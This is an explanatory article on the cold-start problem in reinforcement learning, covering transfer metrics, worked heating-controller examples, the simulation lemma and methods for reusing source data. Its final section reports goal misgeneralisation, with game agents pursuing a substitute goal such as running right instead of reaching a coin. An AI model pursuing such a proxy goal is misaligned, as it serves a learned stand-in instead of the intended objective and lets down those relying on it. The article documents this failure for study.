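# The cold-start problem for reinforcement-learning policies in new domains, and how transfer and experience sharing address it

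## What a cold start is and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action based on what the program observes. Engineers have trained policies to play video games, steer robots and run the heating in buildings. A policy tends to work in the environment where the program learned it, but in another environment it often performs badly until the program has gathered enough experience there. This period of poor performance is called the cold start.

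Engineers shorten a cold start mainly through transfer and experience sharing. Transfer carries over a policy, or the data behind it, from an environment where the program already has experience. Experience sharing gives one program another's records, or lessons drawn from them. Either method can also hurt performance. The effect is easy to misjudge, because a program with a head start may perform better at first, learn faster and still end up worse than one that started with no experience.

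### How a reinforcement-learning agent learns

The learning program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. For example, an agent that controls the heater in one room reads the state (indoor temperature, outdoor temperature and time of day) every 15 minutes, chooses an action (heater off, half power or full power) and receives a reward, which is a single number. The reward might be 1 if the room is comfortable and 0 otherwise, minus the cost of the energy used. The room then warms or cools, and the next step begins.

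An environment is usually described formally as a Markov decision process. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, the environment's dynamics and the expected reward. The dynamics are the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, knowing the earlier history doesn't improve predictions of what comes next. A domain is one such environment, with its own states, actions, dynamics and rewards. Two rooms with the same heater and thermometer but different insulation are different domains because their dynamics differ.

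The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1 in a row are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Heating an office before anyone arrives uses energy now, but the benefit comes two hours later, so an agent that considered only the next reward would never do it.

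Many agents learn by estimating a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. An agent with an exact Q-function would only have to pick the action with the highest value. In practice it starts from a guess and corrects the guess after every step, using the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

TD error = r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

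Suppose the controller estimates the value of half power at 17 degrees as 5.0. It tries half power, receives a reward of 0.6 and reaches a state whose best action it values at 6.0. The target for the estimate is now 0.6 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 6.0, so the TD error is 1.0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves from 5.0 to 5.1. This correction depends on the 6.0, which is also an estimate. If it is wrong, the error spreads to the states that lead there.

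Each recorded step (state, action, reward, next state) is a transition. *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks* (2026) describes a Q-learning agent as storing many transitions in a replay buffer, sampling from it, computing the TD errors and adjusting the network to reduce them. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, connects replay with the assumption that training examples are roughly independent. Consecutive readings from one room are nearly identical, so random draws from the buffer come closer to meeting that assumption. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and they typically learn once from a short stretch of experience and then discard it. The replay buffer is useful for cold starts because the update rule doesn't require the agent to have collected the transitions itself.

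The agent also has to explore by trying actions whose value it does not know. A common rule picks a random action with some small probability and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value. At the start, these estimates are guesses, so even the highest-rated action is close to a random choice.

### Senses of the term

The term "cold start" is common in work on recommender systems, which cannot suggest much to a new user, or promote a new item, until they have recorded some interactions. In reinforcement learning, it refers to at least three situations, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

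A cold start can mean starting with an untrained agent, whose network has random weights and whose buffer is empty. *Decision Theory-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fast Learning* (Wan, Cho and colleagues, 2024) uses the term this way and addresses the problem with a hand-written rule. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the rule favours pushing towards the side on which the pole leans. The rule's preferences are added to the network's output with a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training. Across the simulations, this gave up to 184% more accumulated reward than ordinary training in the initial phase. The method needs a designer who already knows roughly what good behaviour looks like.

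Here, a trained policy that is competent in its source domain, where it or its data came from, must work in a new target domain. Using the policy there without further training is called zero-shot transfer, and continuing to train it on target data is called fine-tuning. Unlike a random network, the policy already has learned behavior, which may or may not suit the target domain. Wan and colleagues mention ReLBOT, a system that transferred trained algorithms from data-rich buildings to new ones, and warn that invalid assumptions about what carries over can lower performance in the target. Negative transfer occurs when transfer leaves the learner worse off than learning the target task from scratch.

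In work on language models, "cold start" often means a round of supervised training done before reinforcement learning to remedy the problem. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) uses the term this way.

### Why small errors matter in long tasks

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and fails if any step fails. A policy that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes the task with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If moving to a new domain lowers its per-step success rate to 99%, that probability falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An engineer who checks single actions in the new domain could easily miss this drop, because nearly all of them would look sensible.

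*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same model to AI agents. A task is a series of steps, each with the same chance of ending the attempt, so the chance of success halves with every fixed increase in length. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, this half-life is 69 steps, and a task of that length succeeds about half the time. For an 80% chance of success, the task can be only about a third as long, or 22 steps.

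The constant rate is a simplification, and studies of language-model agents have reached different conclusions about whether the risk per step rises or falls during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that it rises, and advises planning below the constant-rate estimate. Ord has since concluded that it falls. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length is not enough to tell which is right. If tasks differ in difficulty, the hard ones fail early and the remaining ones look safer, even when the risk within every task is constant. In four preregistered experiments, Zhao asked two open models for twice as many steps, and accuracy on the same first steps dropped each time, so the success rate per step may depend on the number of steps requested.

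A further problem in control tasks is that a mistake usually leaves the policy in an unfamiliar state instead of ending the episode. A heating controller that has let a room fall to 12 degrees is in a state that its training data barely cover, so its next choice is likely to be worse than its last. Over 100 steps, a policy with a 1% error rate would make one bad choice on average if mistakes had no lasting effect, and 37 if the first mistake made every later choice bad. At a 0.1% error rate, the averages are 0.1 and 4.9. Real policies fall between these extremes, depending on how well they recover.

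*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some problems an early error can grow by a factor of 17/16 per step until it reaches a ceiling, which over 98 steps would multiply it by about 380. That is a worst case constructed for the proof, and measured effects are milder. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) varied the length of simulated tasks from 50 to 450 steps and compared two ways of training a policy to imitate an expert. Behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's recorded choices, got markedly worse with length. DAgger, which asks the expert what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, got worse more slowly, probably because it can learn to recover. According to the paper, the deeper cause may have been a mismatch between what the expert did and what the learner could represent, more than a shortage of samples. If so, a source policy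 that no longer fits its domain should cause the same trouble.

The amount of data does matter, though, and a cold start is defined by having little of it. In the robot experiments of *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), compounding error played a significant role only at the smallest scale, 100 demonstrations. At larger scales, it was one influence among several.

### Five measures of transfer

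The standard measures come from Taylor and Stone's 2009 survey, *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*. Each measure compares two learning curves, which plot average return against training steps in the target domain. One curve is for a learner that starts with transferred knowledge, and the other is for a scratch learner, which starts with none.

- Jumpstart is the gain in performance at the first step, before any learning in the target. It leaves out everything that happens once training begins.
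- Time to threshold is the training needed to reach a chosen level of performance. Somebody has to choose the level, and the choice can decide the result.
- Final performance, which Taylor and Stone call asymptotic, is the level at which learning settles. It can be hard to tell when that has happened.
- Total reward is everything the agent earns during training, the area under its curve. It suits tasks with a definite duration, because a slow learner with a slightly higher plateau overtakes a fast one if the run is long enough.
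- Transfer ratio is the area with transfer minus the area without, divided by the area without. Zero means no gain, and a negative number means harm.

The last of these, the transfer ratio, has been defined in three ways. Taylor and Stone first describe it as the ratio of the two totals, so 1 means no gain, and then give the formula with the subtraction. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later survey, defines it as the ratio of the two final performances.

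*Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows how the measures can give conflicting results on real data. The experiments varied the share of parallel workers that trained natively on the target game. Learning without transfer took 435 epochs to reach the threshold, a score of 400.

| Native to other workers | Jumpstart | Epochs to threshold | Plain ratio of total reward |
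|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | none | 357 | 1.56 |
| 2:1 | none | 319 | 1.36 |
| 1:1 | none | 746 | 0.38 |
| 1:3 | none | 872 | 0.36 |

Transfer had no effect on jumpstart in any of the four set-ups. By the other two measures, it helped in two set-ups and did serious harm in the other two. The 2:1 mix reached the threshold soonest, but the 3:1 mix earned the most reward, so the ranking of the two successful set-ups depends on the measure.

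### A worked example

In this invented example, two learners train in the same target domain for 200,000 steps, in episodes of 100 steps. The scratch learner starts at a return of 10, reaches 80 after 100,000 steps and ends at 95. The transferred learner starts at 45, dips to 25 by step 5,000, reaches 80 after 30,000 steps and ends at 90. Return changes linearly between these points.

The scratch learner earns a total reward of 132,500, averaging 45 per episode over its first 1,000 episodes and 87.5 over its second 1,000. The transferred learner earns 159,375, averaging 35 over its first 50 episodes, 52.5 over the next 250 and 85 over the remaining 1,700.

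| Measure | From scratch | With transfer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumpstart | 10 | 45 | 35 higher |
| Time to a return of 80 | 100,000 steps | 30,000 steps | 70,000 steps saved |
| Final performance | 95 | 90 | 5 lower |
| Total reward | 132,500 | 159,375 | 26,875 more |
| Transfer ratio | | | 0.20 |

Under the other two definitions, the same experiment would have a "transfer ratio" of 1.20 or 0.95. A reader who mistook 0.95 for a plain ratio of total reward would conclude that transfer had hurt performance.

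Transfer does better on four of the five measures, but some of these results depend on the experimenter's choices. If the threshold is raised from 80 to 90, the scratch learner reaches it first, at about 167,000 steps against 200,000 for the transferred learner. The transferred learner never reaches 92. Total reward depends on when the experiment stops. If both learners stay at their final levels, the scratch learner earns 5 more per episode and catches up in total reward after 737,500 steps in all, beyond which the transfer ratio is negative. Taylor and Stone also point out that adding a constant to the reward changes the ratio. An extra 100 per episode for both learners lowers it from 0.20 to 0.08 without changing their behaviour.

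The measures are still useful. The 70,000 steps matter to an operator who needs an acceptable controller by next month, and the missing 5 points matter to one who will run the same controller for ten years.

### What the source training costs

The example has so far left out the steps needed to train the source policy. Suppose that training took 200,000 steps. Transfer saves 70,000 steps in each target domain on the way to a return of 80, so the total steps used and saved are as follows.

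| Target domains | With transfer, source training included | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
| 2 | 260,000 steps | 200,000 steps |
| 3 | 290,000 steps | 300,000 steps |

Transfer reduces total training only from the third domain on. The number of domains needed is the training used for the source policy divided by the training saved per domain (here 200,000 / 70,000, or 2.9), rounded up. This assumes that one source policy serves every target equally well, which is optimistic.

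Whether to count the training steps spent on the source task depends on the purpose of the measurement. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes weak transfer, which ignores the time spent training on the source, from strong transfer, which includes it by shifting the learning curve to the right by that amount. Weak transfer is a fair measure for someone who inherits an existing policy, but strong transfer is the fair one for someone who trains a source policy only to transfer it. Taylor and Stone noted in 2009 that most of the methods they surveyed relied on a human to pick the source task and then left out its training time.

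Steps also differ in the resources they require. If a simulated source step uses a tenth of the resources of a real one, the 200,000 source steps are equivalent to 20,000 real ones, and transfer gives a net saving in the first new domain. A newer measure from *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024), the transfer area under the curve, combines final performance on the source task with reward accumulated on the target, but it does not count the steps spent on the source.

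### The scratch baseline, the seeds and the early dip

Every measure above compares a transferred policy with one trained from scratch, so none can be supported without the scratch learner's results. A transferred policy that climbs from 45 to 90 looks successful on its own, but it ends 5 points below a scratch learner that reaches 95. In the Atari example, 746 epochs is a failure because the baseline took only 435. The scratch learner should have the same algorithm, training budget and amount of tuning as the transferred one.

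One run of each is also not enough. Training depends on random numbers, which set the initial weights and the exploratory actions, and the seed that generates them can matter as much as the method. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues trained several algorithms on simulated robots, changing only the seed, and the learning curves from different seeds did not overlap, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The same survey reports that comparing point estimates from five runs per task on a benchmark of Atari games produced false positives more than half the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends reporting intervals instead of single numbers, along with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of runs. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in the field, found that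 even the intervals became trustworthy only at about 100 seeds per algorithm and environment.

Few people who deploy a controller can do 100 runs, so it helps to work out which claims a smaller number can support. If returns vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 15, three seeds per learner give a standard error of about 12 on any difference. The jumpstart of 35 is about three standard errors, so three seeds are enough to detect it. The final gap of 5 is less than half a standard error, and it would take 72 seeds per learner to bring it to two. In a transfer experiment, the source training should use several seeds as well, because repeating only the target training does not show how much results vary between source policies.

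Going by *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the likely cause of the dip from 45 to 25 is value estimates that are not anchored in data from the policy's own behaviour. The dip barely shows in the five measures. Jumpstart comes before it, and time to threshold and final performance come after it. Total reward includes it, but the loss, compared with leaving the policy frozen at 45 until the learner gets back to that level, is about 1,400 out of 159,375, or less than 1%. Yet for some 14,000 steps the agent performs worse than the policy the engineer installed. Wan and colleagues similarly complain that research on sample efficiency tends to overlook unacceptably poor behaviour early in training.

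The remedy is to report the learner's lowest performance and the time it spends below its starting level. For tasks with a limit that the agent must not cross, such as a minimum room temperature, *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) adds two measures. Safety jump-start is how much closer the transferred agent's violations are to the limit in the first episodes, compared with those of an agent trained from scratch. The difference in time to safety is how many fewer interactions the transferred agent needs to become safe. A transferred heating policy can do well on all five of Taylor and Stone's measures and still be unfit to install if its worst week comes in winter, when rooms can get too cold.

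## Judging in advance whether a policy will carry over

All the measures so far need a learning curve from the target domain. An engineer installing a heating controller in a new building doesn't have one yet, and must judge whether the policy will work by comparing the building with the one where the policy was trained. If the two differ only a little, the simulation lemma limits how much reward the policy can lose. This limit is often too loose to be useful, and it doesn't rule out failure when the policy has learned something other than what its designers intended.

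### What can differ between domains

A high return in the source domain does not reliably predict a high return in the target, so the engineer has to compare the two domains. They can differ in five ways, any of which can make a heating policy that worked in the source fail in the target.

| What differs | Example in the new building | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The thermometer hangs above a radiator and reads 2 degrees high | The policy stops heating while the room is still too cold |
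| Dynamics | The walls lose heat twice as fast | Heating starts two hours before opening time, as before, and staff arrive to a cold office |
| Rewards | Electricity costs three times as much in the early evening | The policy runs the heater at full power at the most expensive hour |
| Available actions | The heater has no half-power setting | The policy sends a command that the heater rejects, and the room gets no heat |
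| Hidden variables | Rooms are empty more often, and no sensor records this directly | The policy heats empty rooms |

These differences can be hard to tell apart from logs. If the temperature reading rises slowly, the walls may be thin or the thermometer may be in a draught. More heat would compensate for thin walls, but a thermometer in a draught needs to be moved.

A heater's manual lists its available actions, but in other domains, finding out whether an action is allowed can take most of the effort. In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) give the example of civil engineering, where each action refines a design and checking it against the project's constraints may require long simulations. Practitioners often handle this by giving invalid actions a negative reward. They object that this mixes validity, a yes-or-no fact that one attempt settles, with noisy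 rewards that take many attempts to estimate.

Their algorithms instead keep track of every rule for valid actions that fits the answers so far. To transfer, the learner starts with only the rules close to the source domain's rule. Across 1,000 random simulated domains with 10 states and 5 actions, this greatly reduced the reward lost in the target domain, most of all when the source and target rules were close. In the simulations, the learner knew how far apart the two rules could be, which an engineer would have to find out.

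### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh introduced the simulation lemma in 2002, in work on exploration. It applies to two domains with the same states, actions and rewards but slightly different dynamics, where every reward is between 0 and R. For every state and action, the next-state probabilities in the two domains differ by at most e in total variation, which is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. If the only outcomes of heating a room at half power are warm and cold, and the room ends up warm 80% of the time in one building and 79% in the other, the total variation is 0.01.

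Take one fixed policy. Let V be its value in the source domain, meaning the return it expects from each state, and V′ its value in the target. Let P and P′ be the next-state probabilities under this policy, and r its expected reward. Each value is the reward now plus the discounted average value of the next state:

V = r + γPV and V′ = r + γP′V′

Subtracting one from the other and regrouping gives

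V − V′ = γ(P − P′)V + γP′(V − V′)

The term with (P − P′) is the change in value from taking one step under the wrong dynamics. Values lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ), the sum of R + γR + γ²R and so on. Moving a share e of the probability from the best next state to the worst therefore changes the average value of the next state by at most eR/(1 − γ).

The other term is an average of the gaps at later states, so it is at most γD, where D is the largest gap at any state. Together these give

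D ≤ γeR/(1 − γ) + γD, and so D ≤ γeR/(1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much value a single wrong step can lose, and the other reflects how many steps could go wrong.

The engineer usually wants to know how far the best source policy falls short of the best target policy in the target domain. The source policy loses at most D when it moves from the source domain to the target. The best target policy gains at most D from the same move, and it is no better than the source policy in the source domain. The shortfall is therefore at most 2D.

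With R = 1, e = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the highest possible value is 10 and the source policy loses at most 1.8. At γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100 and the bound is 198, so the bound is uninformative. The bound is below the highest possible value only if e is less than (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is about 0.056 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99.

With a step every 15 minutes, γ = 0.9 corresponds to planning about two and a half hours ahead, and γ = 0.99 to about a day. A controller that stores heat overnight needs the longer horizon, and at γ = 0.99 the guarantee fails unless the buildings are nearly identical. If the rewards also differ by up to d per step, D grows by d/(1 − γ).

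Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace part of this looseness to the derivation. It counts a fresh error of e at every step, even after the errors add up to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two domains' distributions over states still overlap, which after t steps is at least (1 − e)ᵗ. For one policy with identical rewards and R = 1, they get

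D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

This lowers D from 0.90 to 0.83 at γ = 0.9 and from 99 to 49.7 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.99, doubling D to account for the source policy's shortfall gives 99.5 out of a possible 100, which is still too close to the maximum to be useful.

Lobel and Parr show that this bound is the best possible for a single policy by constructing a case that reaches it. A machine earns 1 per step forever in one domain, but in the other it has a 1% chance per step of breaking down, after which it earns nothing. At γ = 0.99, the machine is worth 100 in the first domain and 50.3 in the second.

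### What the bound can and cannot tell an engineer

That worst case depends on the breakdown being permanent. If a broken machine instead has a 50% chance per step of working again in both domains, the dynamics still differ by 0.01, but the machine's value in the second domain is 98.1, a loss of 1.9 instead of 49.7. An engineer therefore learns more by asking whether the new building has failures that the policy can't recover from, such as a frozen pipe, than by estimating e precisely.

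Estimating e is difficult. It is the largest difference over all states and actions, including those the policy never meets, so one unusual room can determine it. Even for a single state and action, estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,500 observations. An engineer who had collected that many for every state and action would no longer have a cold-start problem.

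Total variation also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If a room always reaches 20.00 degrees in the source and 19.98 in the target, the total variation is 1, the largest possible, although the difference is too small for anyone to notice. Lobel and Parr point to related results that use other measures of similarity, and a measure that accounts for distance suits temperatures better.

The bound is most useful for confirming that a policy will carry over, since a small value guarantees this but a large one doesn't predict failure. The guarantee also requires that the policy have the same observations and actions in both domains. For example, a thermometer that reads 2 degrees high doesn't change the physics of the building, so an engineer who compared only the physics would find e = 0, but the room would still be too cold.

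### Similar domains, different Q-functions

An engineer may also want to reuse the source Q-function or train a new one on source transitions. Small differences between domains cause an extra problem here because a Q-value includes all future rewards, so the differences add up. *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Chai, Chen and Fan, 2025) uses a two-step task in which the first step gives no reward in either domain. The domains differ in one coefficient of the second step's reward, which is 1.0 in the target and 1.2 in the source. The first step's Q-functions therefore also differ, with a coefficient of about 1.19 in the target and 1.39 in the source. In a long task the effect can be much larger. If every reward differs by 0.05, the Q-values differ by 0.5 at γ = 0.9 and by 5 at γ = 0.99.

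The learning target, or Bellman target, r + γ · max Q(s′, ·), causes the trouble. Suppose γ = 0.9, the controller picks half power in a certain state, and the source and target domains compare as follows.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the room ends up warm | 80% | 70% |
| Value of the warm state | 10 | 8 |
| Value of the cold state | 5 | 4 |

The average learning target is 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = 8.7 in the source and 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4) = 6.62 in the target. The rewards and the probabilities each differ by only 0.1, yet the learning targets differ by more than 2. A learner that pools source and target data averages the two, which biases its estimate. *One-Step Bellman Alignment Enables Provably Efficient Transfer in Online RL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this bias persists however much target data the learner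 adds to the pool.

Their remedy, which Chai and colleagues had introduced for fixed datasets, is re-weighted targeting. It replaces the learning target of each source transition with

r_source + γ · w · max Q_target(s′, ·), where w = p_target(s′ | s, a) / p_source(s′ | s, a)

The update now uses the target domain's Q-function to estimate future value, and the weight w corrects for the different dynamics. In the example, w is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 when the room ends up warm and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 when it ends up cold. The new learning targets are 6.9 and 6.0, and their average over the source data is 0.8 × 6.9 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 6.72.

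This exceeds the correct 6.62 by exactly 0.1, the difference in reward. The rest of the gap cancels because multiplying a source probability by w gives the target probability. The remaining gap is fixed for each state and action, while the original gap changed whenever the value estimates did. The learner can therefore fit a Q-function to the plentiful source data and use its few target transitions to learn the correction.

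The method's weights depend on the target's dynamics, which an agent in a cold start barely knows. If the target reaches a state that the source never does, computing the weight would require dividing by zero. The difference in rewards must also be simpler to learn than the Q-function itself, or learning the correction would take as much data as starting over.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds whose source rewards were the target rewards plus random noise. It did better than learning from target data alone, while naive pooling often did worse. Because these experiments varied the rewards, they don't show how well the method works when the agent has to estimate the weights from a few days of data in a new building.

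### When source data stops helping

Even with this correction, source data becomes less valuable as target data accumulates. Chai and colleagues derive error bounds that show why. A learner that uses only n target trajectories has to learn the whole Q-function from them, and its error shrinks roughly as n⁻ᵃ. With transfer, the learner needs target data only for the correction, which is easier to learn, so that part of the error shrinks faster, as n⁻ᵇ with b larger than a. But transfer also leaves an error of roughly N⁻ᵃ/η from the N source trajectories, which more target data doesn't reduce. Here η is between 0 and 1, and it is lower when trajectories in the two domains visit states in very different proportions.

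The table shows the pattern for a = 0.5, b = 0.8 and N = 10,000. The numbers are illustrative and leave out constants, logarithms and a factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

| Target trajectories | Error from target data alone | Error with transfer, η = 1 | Error with transfer, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.035 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.014 | 0.024 |
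| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| 100,000 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

With η = 1, transfer stops helping at just under 9,000 target trajectories, and with η = 0.5 at about 2,000. Chai and colleagues conclude that a learner should use all its source data while it has few target trajectories compared with the pool, and discard the source data after that. They offer this as a remark on their bounds and leave a full analysis of learning during deployment to later work. The comparison also assumes identical dynamics. If the dynamics differ, estimating the weights adds another error that only target data can reduce, and transfer helps only if the dynamics are at least as easy to learn as the Q-function.

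An engineer can give source data a different weight from target data, or reuse only part of it. For learning from fixed datasets, *Provable Domain Adaptation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Samples* (2024) derives the best weight for the source data from the gap in dynamics and the number of target samples. Weighting the two datasets equally or using only one is typically not optimal. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes that wherever the source and target dynamics differ, they differ by a clear margin. Its algorithm can then identify where they differ and reuse source data elsewhere, which provably avoids harmful transfer and needs fewer target samples than learning from scratch.

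Sloman, Caprio and Kaski (2026), in *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift*, describe the same trade-off in general terms, outside reinforcement learning. Their bound on a learner's error is a sum that includes separate terms for the limits of the model, scarce data and the shift between domains. In their example, a hospital can train a predictive model on many records from dissimilar places or on a few local ones. Using more outside records lowers the error from scarce data but can raise the error from the shift.

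### When the variable that changed is hidden

The methods above assume that the agent observes everything that affects the reward. If it doesn't, a source model can be accurate and still lead to the wrong choices in the target. Deng, Kyrki and Baumann (2025) show this in *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability* using a bandit, which is simpler than a Markov decision process because each choice earns a reward but doesn't affect later states. They measure regret, the total reward lost compared with the best possible choices.

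Their simplest simulation can be restated as a heating problem. The controller must decide whether to heat a room, and its only input is a motion sensor that detects people in 80% of occupied rooms and gives a false alarm in 10% of empty ones. It receives a reward of 1 for heating an occupied room or leaving an empty one cold, and 0 otherwise. Rooms are occupied 90% of the time in the source building and 50% of the time in the target building. The sensor's detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both.

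In the source building, a room with a silent sensor is probably occupied. Rooms are occupied with a silent sensor 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the time and empty with a silent sensor 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time, so a room with a silent sensor is occupied two-thirds of the time. The best policy is to heat every room. In the target building, the corresponding figures are 10% and 45%, so a room with a silent sensor is empty 82% of the time and the controller should leave it unheated.

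A controller that copies the source model keeps heating every room. It is right half the time, while the best policy is right 85% of the time, so its regret grows by an average of 0.35 per decision, reaching 350 after 1,000 decisions and 3,500 after 10,000. Deng and colleagues found the same linear growth in their simulations. The regret of agents that learned from scratch in the target domain grew ever more slowly, so after enough decisions any such agent will have less total regret than the copy.

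If the controller could see who was in each room, copying would do no harm, because the best action for an occupied room is the same in both buildings. Deng and colleagues use this fact to repair the transfer. They keep what the source data shows about each action in each hidden condition, and recompute how likely each condition is given the sensor:

p_target(y | w, x) = Σ p_source(y | z, x) · p_target(z | w), summed over the hidden conditions z

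Here y is the reward, w the sensor reading and x the action. The target building's occupancy rate can be calculated from how often its sensor fires, so nobody has to count people there. The sensor fires 45% of the time, so the rate is (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 50%. This method requires occupancy records from the source building and a sensor that is equally reliable in both buildings.

In the simulations, this agent avoided the harm from copying, but in the simple binary problem it did not do significantly better than starting from scratch. It learned faster than both alternatives when the observations were more complex, built from child-health records and images of handwritten digits. In one of the two image settings, however, its estimate of the hidden variable stayed closer to the source distribution than to the target distribution.

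### Several environments that fit the same training data

An agent can lack information about a new domain even when all its sensors work. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that trains in a few zoos and must find the otters in a new one. It can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or read a map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot learns to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches it to use the map. If it can read only 80% of new maps, it would do better in a new zoo by looking through the windows.

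The map contains the answer, but after limited training, several ways of reading it fit all the training zoos equally well, and the robot can't know which is right. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent doesn't see the full state. Here the hidden part is the identity of the environment. Each episode takes place in one environment drawn from those consistent with the training data, and the agent must act without knowing which. They call this an epistemic POMDP because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge. If the assumed probabilities of the environments are right, a policy's expected return in this process equals its expected return at deployment.

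The best policy for such a process can differ greatly from the best policy for training. Ghosh and colleagues use a task in which an agent guesses an image's label, loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps going until it is right. Suppose the agent gives one label an 80% chance and another 20%, and an episode ends after at most 100 guesses.

- An agent that always makes the likelier guess loses nothing 80% of the time and 100 points otherwise, for an average loss of 20.
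- An agent that remembers its mistakes switches after one wrong guess, for an average loss of 0.2.
- The best agent without a memory picks the likelier label two thirds of the time and the other one third, for an average loss of about 0.8.

All three policies could score the same in training, where the agent knows every label. Standard algorithms tend towards the one that repeats itself, because a fully observed environment always has a best policy that gives the same answer in the same state. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such a policy can do arbitrarily worse than the best one at deployment. Adding randomness doesn't reliably fix this, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent should be in each state.

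LEEP trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing with a combined policy. It was tested on four video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. After training on 200 levels, LEEP clearly beat PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, on unseen levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the untrained policy. LEEP avoided this decline, though it only crudely approximates the full process because it uses four policies to represent every possible environment.

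An engineer can check for this weakness before installation by simulating a jammed valve, which leaves the room cold whatever the controller does with that heater. A policy without memory or randomness will repeat the same command as long as the readings stay the same, while one that can adapt will try another heater.

### The wrong goal, pursued well

A policy may also act capably in a new domain but earn little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a heating controller could learn to warm offices from 8 to 6 because people were there at those hours in every source building. In a building staffed only at night, it would heat empty rooms during the day and leave the workers cold.

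In their best-known experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, they always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Going right had earned the agents as much reward in training as going for the coin, and was apparently easier to learn.

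The same thing happened with other kinds of cue. In one maze game, agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless and collecting them delayed the reward.

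Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for the failure. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and a substitute goal must coincide with the intended one in training but not in deployment. Varied training therefore protects against the failure only if the variation separates the two goals. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze where cheese was always near the upper right corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

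A few such levels may not be enough to prevent the problem if training only approximately maximises average return, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Suppose that 1% of levels have a misplaced coin and an agent that only runs right misses the coin in all of them. Its average return is 9.9 out of 10, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum could easily settle on this behaviour. But its regret on the levels with a misplaced coin is the full 10 points. An agent trained to minimise its worst expected regret can't neglect those levels, and the study proves that this objective rules the failure out.

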